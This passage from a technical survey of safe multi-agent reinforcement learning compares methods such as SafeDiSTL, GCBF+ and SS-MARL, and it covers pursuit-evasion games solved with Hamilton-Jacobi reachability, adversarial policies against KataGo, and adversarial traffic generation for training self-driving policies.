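If both numbers are zero or less, the team is safe and the task costs no more than z. At run time, each robot uses local information to search for the lowest z that meets both conditions. For example, if a task would cost 8 with a collision and 12 without one, a z of 8 is too low, and the robots settle on 12. Because the formula uses the worst violation, many safe steps can't compensate for one collision. Crazyflie drones have also flown with Def-MARL, but its policies, too, are neural networks that only approximate the exact solution.

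### Dividing the blame for a shared violation

In GCBF+ and SS-MARL, each robot has its own safety condition. Zheng and colleagues study teams that share a single limit. Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards an obstacle. To get around it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty when the package hits the obstacle, the two that were pushing correctly also learn to hold back, and the team can get stuck.

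SafeDiSTL divides the penalty according to how much each robot's action affected the violation. It first measures how far the package has intruded into the required clearance, and penalizes only increases beyond the previous maximum. If the package intrudes by 2 cm, then 5 cm, then 3 cm, the added penalties are 2, 3 and 0, which sum to the run's worst intrusion of 5 cm.

The program then uses the simulator's equations of motion to calculate how much a small change in each robot's action would have affected the worst violation of the run. This includes delayed effects, such as an early push that sends the package toward the obstacle. The program divides each added penalty among the robots in proportion to these effects.

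| Robot | Influence | Share | Cost with equal blame | Cost with divided blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 3 | 5.4 |
| B | 3 | 30% | 3 | 2.7 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 3 | 0.9 |

*A worked example for the step that added a cost of 3. The average per robot is 3 in both cases.*

Dividing the cost this way changes what each robot learns from a violation. It doesn't change how strict the limit is, because the penalty weight still depends on the team's undivided cost.

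The calculation uses the size of each influence but not its direction. A robot pulling the package away from the obstacle can therefore get a large share of the cost, along with the robot pushing it closer. Zheng and colleagues leave this for future work.

The researchers tested SafeDiSTL on package transport and on a navigation task in which four robots had to stay close enough to keep a radio network connected. They also ran four versions that split the cost equally but used different cost formulas and update rules.

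| Method | Transport, 1 obstacle | 2 obstacles | 3 obstacles | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (ignores cost) | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 32.8% |
| Equal blame, best version | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 12.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% | 43.9% |

*Share of runs in which the team reached its goal without a violation, averaged over six training runs, from Zheng and colleagues.*

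With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely about five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs, and SafeDiSTL kept the package clear of the obstacles in only 17.4% of runs. MACPO never delivered the package and rarely kept it clear, although its results on the original tasks were nearly perfect.

The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian isn't entirely fair, because the robots using SafeDiSTL shared one policy while those using the two older algorithms had separate ones. Sharing a policy had greatly improved SS-MARL. The versions with equal blame also shared a policy, so they are a better comparison. Compared with them, dividing the blame clearly helped in transport with one or two obstacles and in navigation.

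Dividing the blame unequally didn't help in a third task, where six learners controlled how many cars could enter a central area from six surrounding districts. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, which ignored the congestion limit. One of the versions with equal blame completed 79% as many as MAPPO and exceeded the limit almost as rarely as SafeDiSTL. How the blame is divided may matter less here because the districts all affect the centre in much the same way, unlike robots pushing a package from different sides.

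The limits in these tasks concerned a package near fixed obstacles, a radio network and congestion, and none of the tasks counted collisions between robots as violations. SafeDiSTL is therefore promising for shared limits in general, but it hasn't yet been shown to make moving robots better at avoiding each other.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What each robot uses while running | Largest team tested | How the limit applies |
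|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian | The full state, in the original theory | Parts of simulated robots | Separate average limits |
| SS-MARL | Nearby objects and neighbours' messages | 96 | Separate average limits |
| Distributed primal-dual learning | Neighbours' states and estimated policies | 25 transmitters | Separate average limits |
| GCBF+ | Lidar and neighbours' states | Over 1,000 | No violation at any step |
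| SafeDiSTL | Own observations, including teammates' positions in the robot tasks | 6 traffic controllers | One team limit, divided by influence |

*Information, team size and type of limit, from Gu and colleagues, Du and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.*

The methods that work in the largest teams use only local information while running, but they train centrally. During training, SS-MARL evaluates the whole team's situation, and GCBF+ computes safe commands for all the robots together. Central training is practical for a fleet with one owner, who can train a small team in simulation and copy the policy to every robot.

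### Meeting a robot from outside the team

Testing a team with more robots doesn't show how it copes with agents that behave differently from its members. When Du and colleagues went from 3 robots to 96, the 93 added robots ran the same policy as the original three, so they reacted in the same way.

Agents outside the team undermine the theory behind both MACPO and SafeDiSTL. MACPO's bound covers changes in the team's own policies. A person who was in the training scenes counts as part of the environment, but the bound no longer applies if someone behaves differently from anyone in training, because that changes the safety costs. SafeDiSTL differentiates through the simulator's equations, so it would also need equations for an outside agent's motion.

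The rule in GCBF+ assumes that a robot's neighbours also follow the learned policy. Suppose two robots are 1 metre apart and approaching head-on, and the rule lets the gap close at 1 m/s at first, and more slowly as it shrinks. If each robot limits itself to half of the permitted closing speed, both slow down as they approach and never touch. If a cart that keeps coming at 0.8 m/s replaces one of them, and the remaining robot still uses its half, the two collide after about one second.

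Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for not distinguishing teammates from other objects. A robot that treats everything as uncooperative becomes too cautious, and one that treats an obstacle as a teammate may hit it. Their own method, GCBF+, therefore labels the two differently. Teammates share their states, while the robot detects everything else as lidar points. But those points give only position, not velocity, so at any given moment they don't show whether an object is moving, like a walking person, or fixed, like a pillar.

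The best available evidence comes from flights in which Crazyflie drones safely exchanged positions among static and moving obstacles, which shows that a team can handle some moving outsiders. The flights don't provide a collision rate or show what happens when the outsider is another robot that reacts by its own rules. The other tests described here include no robot or person from outside the team.

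A robot from another well-trained team could be more dangerous than a careless one. Suppose one company's robots have learned that eastbound traffic goes first in a corridor, and another's have learned that westbound traffic does. Neither company ever has a collision among its own robots. But when the first company's eastbound robot meets the second company's westbound robot, both go and they collide. When the first company's westbound robot meets the second company's eastbound robot, both wait. Every mixed encounter therefore fails, whereas if each robot tossed a coin to decide whether to go, one would get through half the time.

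The closest measurement comes from Yao and colleagues, whose simulated robot came to rely on pedestrians stepping aside. A robot trained only with cooperative teammates could come to rely on them in the same way.

Researchers could test this directly by training two teams separately with the same method, swapping one robot between them, and counting collisions before and after. Replacing a teammate with a robot that never changes course would show how well the others can avoid collisions without its help. Neither test requires the new robot to be hostile, as a compromised teammate might be.

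## Agents that try to cause a collision

A hostile driver or robot chooses its movements to cause a collision, and sometimes the agent has no safe response.

On open ground, no training method or shield can protect an agent limited to 1 m/s from an adversary that chases it at 1.5 m/s. If the adversary starts 5 metres away and always heads straight for the agent, the gap shrinks by at least 0.5 metres every second, whichever way the agent goes, and they touch within 10 seconds. The agent can be made safe only by limiting the adversary or where the chase takes place.

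### The chase as a game

Worst-case safety can be treated as a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent tries to maximize the smallest distance between them over the period considered, and the adversary tries to minimize it. Let V be that smallest distance when both play optimally, minus the distance at which they collide. If V is above zero, the agent can avoid a collision during that period. Otherwise, the adversary can force one.

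Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to calculate V by working backwards. With no time left to play, V is simply the present gap. As the time left, τ, increases, V changes according to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂τ = max over a, min over b, of ∇V · f(x, a, b)

Here x is the state, a is the agent's action, b is the adversary's action, and f is how fast the state changes as a result. The slope ∇V measures how much V changes with each state variable.

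In the chase, the state is just the gap. The agent can widen it by 1 m/s and the adversary can close it by 1.5 m/s, so V falls by 0.5 metres for each extra second of play:

V = gap − 0.5τ

With a gap of 5 metres, V reaches zero at τ = 10 seconds. In games where the gap can shrink and then grow again, the calculation must also prevent V from increasing as τ increases, because a collision still counts if the gap later grows.

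In the formula, the adversary chooses after the agent, so it can react instantly to whatever the agent does. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee covers the worst case because the adversary has this advantage. The states where V is above zero form the safe set that a shield needs, and the slope of V gives the agent's best action in each of them.

A shield can wrongly count an agent as safe if the period it checks is too short. In the chase, if the shield checks only the next 5 seconds, V is 2.5 metres and the agent counts as safe, although the adversary is certain to catch it 5 seconds after that period ends.

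### Too many variables for a grid

Most games have no simple formula for V, so a program divides the possible states into a grid and calculates V at each point. With 101 points per variable, the grid for two cars described by their relative position and heading has about a million points. Adding both cars' speeds raises this to about 10 billion. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) gives the example of 15 vehicles with three variables each, which would need about 10⁹⁰ points.

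Some systems can be split into smaller ones that a program can solve separately. One can also train a neural network to approximate V, so the program stores the network's weights instead of a grid. Training reduces the network's residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation, at randomly chosen states.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies a learned approximation to a game with ten variables, in which two pursuers chase one evader around an obstacle. The learned evader escaped in all 50 trials against pursuers controlled by a conventional planner, but learned pursuers caught it 42% of the time. An agent that always escapes one opponent may therefore still be unsafe against a better one.

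A small residual doesn't show that V is right either. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (2026), using a chase whose exact answer they knew. The pursuer moved at 1.2 and the evader at 1, on surfaces whose opposite edges join up. The time to capture is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds, as on open ground, unless the game ends first.

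They trained four kinds of network, with 30 runs each. A standard network reached a small residual in every run but was wrong over most of the states each time. In the two-dimensional game, its answer was typically within 5% of the correct time in only a third of the states. A network that received the shortest distance between the players as an input was right in all 30 runs.

The standard network failed because many wrong solutions also satisfy the equation almost everywhere. They violate it only along creases, where the slope changes direction abruptly, and random checks are rarely close enough to a crease to detect this. The wrong solutions never overestimate the time to capture, but they can still be dangerous. The agent chooses its direction from the slope, so it would run towards its pursuer where the slope points the wrong way.

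Jimenez and colleagues also found a way to detect these errors without knowing the correct solution. In this game, that solution can have peaks but no valleys, so a program can look for valleys by comparing the network's values at three neighbouring points. The test relies on a convex Hamiltonian, a mathematical property that many games lack.

*HJ-Gauss* estimates V from random samples instead of a grid and reports residuals below 0.01 for its game with 15 vehicles. Its method differs from the networks that Jimenez and colleagues tested, so it may not have the same weakness, but the residuals alone aren't enough to tell.

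### Which limits restore safety

The simplest limit on the adversary is on its speed. If it is no faster than the agent, the agent can run directly away on open ground and the gap never shrinks.

Walls make this harder, because the agent eventually runs out of room. *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* describes a lion chasing a gladiator in a closed circular arena, where both have the same top speed. The gladiator can still avoid capture forever by running along an endless series of ever shorter straight lines. But this result assumes that both are points, and the strategy doesn't keep any minimum distance between them, which a physical robot would need.

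A refuge can protect an agent from a faster adversary. Suppose the original chase includes a door 8 metres from the agent, directly away from the adversary. The agent reaches it after 8 seconds, when the adversary is still a metre away, and is safe if it can shut the door at once.

Restricting where the adversary can go may help even more. *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* also describes a woman in a rowing boat on a circular lake, with a villain on the shore who runs four times as fast as she rows. She can outrun him on land, so she only has to reach some point on the shore before he does.

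Suppose the lake has a radius of 100 metres. She first rows in a circle of radius 23 metres around the centre. He runs four times as fast as she rows, but his circle is more than four times as long, so he falls behind. Once he is on the opposite side, she rows straight for the nearest shore, 77 metres away. He can run 308 metres in that time but has to cover 314.

An agent can also exploit a pursuer's limited ability to turn. In the homicidal chauffeur game, which the mathematician Rufus Isaacs introduced in 1951, a fast car chases a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. LaValle's *Differential Game Theory* (2020) compares the pedestrian to a bullfighter dodging a charging bull. The car can't turn sharply enough to reach the areas close beside it.

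If both keep a constant speed, the driver can always catch the pedestrian when

c/R > θ sin θ + cos θ − 1

where c is the distance between their centres at which they collide, R is the car's smallest turning radius, and sin θ is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. If the left side is smaller than the right, the pedestrian can escape forever unless the car starts too close.

| Adversary's speed | Turning radius above which the agent can escape |
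|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 6.3 m |
| 3 m/s | 14.3 m |

*A worked example for an agent moving at 1 m/s, with a collision distance of 0.8 metres.*

The adversary from the original chase is therefore no longer certain to succeed if it needs more than 3.5 metres to turn. Exarchos and Tsiotras, in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, cite the general rule that a pursuer can guarantee capture from any starting position only if it is faster than the evader and not much less manoeuvrable.

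Exarchos and Tsiotras study the reverse case, in which the agent turns slowly and the adversary is nimble but no faster. If the agent isn't moving towards the adversary at all, it can escape by driving straight on. Otherwise, it should turn away as sharply as it can, though the adversary may still be able to hit it. By their formula, at equal speeds an adversary directly ahead can force a collision from up to about 2.3 turning radii away, or about 12 metres for a car with a turning radius of 5 metres. The agent can't brake in their model, so the model suits a ship or an aeroplane better than a road vehicle.

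An adversary may also lose sight of the agent. *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer* (2026) shows when a pursuer that can drive forwards and backwards can keep a slower agent in view. At the speeds in the original chase, a pursuer with a field of view at least 84 degrees wide can do so forever by reversing in a straight line. If the field of view is narrower, the agent can escape from view from some positions. Reversing to keep the agent in sight doesn't bring the pursuer any closer, so even a wide view may not be enough to cause a collision.

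All of these limits are physical, unlike the traffic rules that lane-change shields rely on, which a hostile driver can ignore.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An adversary without superior speed may still succeed by finding situations that a learned policy handles badly. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against fixed policies in simulated contests between humanoid robots. Some opponents won by collapsing into odd positions on the ground rather than by playing well. The policies had trained against capable opponents and did badly against behaviour they had never encountered.

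One defence is to train the policy against the adversary that beat it. Experiments with the board game Go show how much this helps. Go involves no collisions, but it is a useful test because an opponent can influence the policy only through legal moves, which both players can see, so any weakness lies in the policy's decisions.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that repeatedly beat KataGo, a very strong Go program, with a tactic involving a circular group of stones. KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from positions where this tactic was under way, and KataGo gradually became immune to that adversary. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won again, although this took more computing power than attacking a version without the defence.

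*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested KataGo after another year of this training. A new adversary beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. It used a different trick that led KataGo to keep giving away two stones. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more positions before each move. Human experts could also copy the attacks.

Testing a robot or car against a fixed attacker measures only its protection from that attacker. A stronger test would keep the finished policy unchanged and train a new attacker against it.

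### Training in hostile traffic

Real driving data contain few collisions, so researchers generate dangerous traffic for training policies. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chosen collision and works backwards to generate the traffic that leads to it.

The program takes a recorded traffic scene and adds another car. It picks the time of the collision, the angle at which the new car hits the agent, and the new car's speed. A neural network trained on ordinary driving then predicts where the new car would have been before the collision, working back in half-second steps to the start of the scene. The other vehicles keep their recorded movements.

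Liu and colleagues trained a simulated driver on 500 recorded scenes, with one attack added to a copy of each. They then tested it on 100 new scenes, both with and without attacks. In a second experiment, they updated the attacks during training, based on how the simulated driver had recently driven. They also tested CAT, an earlier method of generating attacks.

| Training scenes | Collisions, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Collisions, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
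|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 14% | 72% | 30% | 60% |
| With fixed CAT attacks | 14% | 71% | 29% | 62% |
| With fixed Adv-BMT attacks | 11% | 73% | 25% | 63% |
| With updated CAT attacks | 10% | 74% | 22% | 63% |
| With updated Adv-BMT attacks | 9% | 74% | 22% | 63% |

*Averages over eight training runs, from Liu and colleagues.*

Training with fixed Adv-BMT attacks reduced collisions by about a sixth in attacked scenes and a fifth in ordinary traffic. The collision rate in attacked scenes varied by about 5 percentage points between training runs, as much as the improvement itself, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Updating the attacks helped more, and when they were updated, the choice of generator made little difference. This fits results from Go, where a policy learned to resist a fixed opponent but not one that kept adapting.

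These attacks are also weaker than a real pursuer's. The attacking car follows a path planned in advance, so it can't steer towards the agent if the agent does something unexpected. That probably explains why even the agent trained without attacks avoided a collision in 70% of the attacked scenes. The same generator produced the test attacks and the Adv-BMT training attacks, so the results don't show how well the trained agent would cope with a different kind of attacker. The trained agent is also still far from safe, since it collides in 9% of ordinary scenes.

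An adversary that learns can respond as the situation develops. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first trained an agent on a simulated motorway among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. They then kept that agent's policy fixed and trained other cars to make it crash. Finally, they trained a new agent among these hostile cars.

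| Outcome | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the agent crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Only the adversary crashes | −1 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |

*How Srinivasan and colleagues rewarded the adversary.*

The adversary gets the highest reward when it makes the agent crash without being hit itself, for example by forcing the agent into another car. A safety rule based only on distance to the adversary could miss this danger.

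Over 100 simulated runs among hostile cars, the new agent earned more reward and lasted longer than the original one. But Srinivasan and colleagues don't report collision rates, or how the new agent performed in ordinary traffic, so the evidence for improved safety is weaker than for Adv-BMT. They also tested the new agent against the adversary it had trained against, a kind of test that made KataGo's defence look stronger than it was.

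### Impossible attacks and needless caution

One objection to this kind of training is that it can make an agent too cautious to be useful. If the simulated adversary can do things that no real car can, such as jumping sideways into the next lane, the agent may learn to give up speed and convenience by staying far from all traffic or hardly moving at all.

Liu and colleagues filter out implausible attacks. Their program rejects an attacking car that barely moves and waits for the agent, or one that turns too sharply. But the turning limit of 0.8 radians per metre is loose. If the car moves steadily, it allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, much tighter than an ordinary car can manage. In a separate comparison, the attacking car hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, more often than with three earlier methods.

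Even so, the agents trained with Adv-BMT attacks showed no sign of excessive caution. In ordinary traffic, they completed slightly more of their routes than the agent trained without attacks. Half of their training scenes contained no attack, which may have helped them keep driving normally.

Attacks can also be limited to critical moments. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that constant attacks make an agent cautious throughout a journey, even though most of the danger comes in a few moments. Their adversary has a fixed number of attacks per run and learns when to use them. The agent trains on a mixture of attacked and normal driving, so the rare attacks still influence its policy without dominating it.

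At the standard settings, the agent collided in 3.67% of runs, 46.1% lower than with existing methods. It also had fewer collisions when the attacks were continuous. The training methods compared differ in several ways, so these results don't show how much limiting the attacks helped.

How much to limit the adversary depends on the purpose. Training against plausible attacks prepares an agent for careless or aggressive drivers. Someone who wants a crash may do things ordinary drivers never do, so a guarantee of safety against them has to cover every movement their vehicle can physically make.

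### Adversaries that change what the agent observes

Wei and colleagues study an adversary that alters the agent's observations rather than driving a car itself. For example, it may make a nearby vehicle seem further away or slower than it is. This adversary is limited by how large an error it can introduce, whereas one that chases the agent is limited by its speed and turning.

The pursuit calculations assume that the agent knows where everything is. A safety margin can cover errors of limited size, but if an adversary can make a car disappear from the observations, a shield that relies on those observations will allow a path straight through the car.

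The adversary's goal also affects what the agent learns. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of training an adversary to reduce the agent's reward. Driving rewards also cover speed and comfort, so the adversary may learn to cause delays instead of crashes.

With the reward that Wei and colleagues use, an adversary trained only to reduce the agent's reward can sometimes do better by slowing the car down than by causing a crash. At each step, the agent receives its speed as a fraction of a reference maximum, minus 1 if it crashes. Slowing the car from full speed to half speed for ten steps therefore reduces the total reward by 5, while the penalty for a crash is only 1. A crash can also reduce future reward by ending the run, but this loss is small if the run is almost over.

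Fan and colleagues reward their adversary only for collisions. The adversary can plan several steps ahead, because a small change in acceleration may not cause a crash until later. Training also limits the agent's estimated risk of collision under correct observations, to keep it safe when nobody is interfering. The researchers report a success rate at least 27.9% higher than with existing methods.

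*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that a few compromised members can cause serious safety violations in a robot team trained to stay within safety limits.

Training an agent to handle false observations may not prepare it for a car that swerves into it, and vice versa. An agent that may face both needs to be tested on each separately and on both together, because a chase leaves much less room for measurement error. In the original chase with a door 8 metres away, the agent escapes with only 1 metre to spare. If it overestimates its initial distance from the adversary by more than that, the adversary catches it before it reaches the door.
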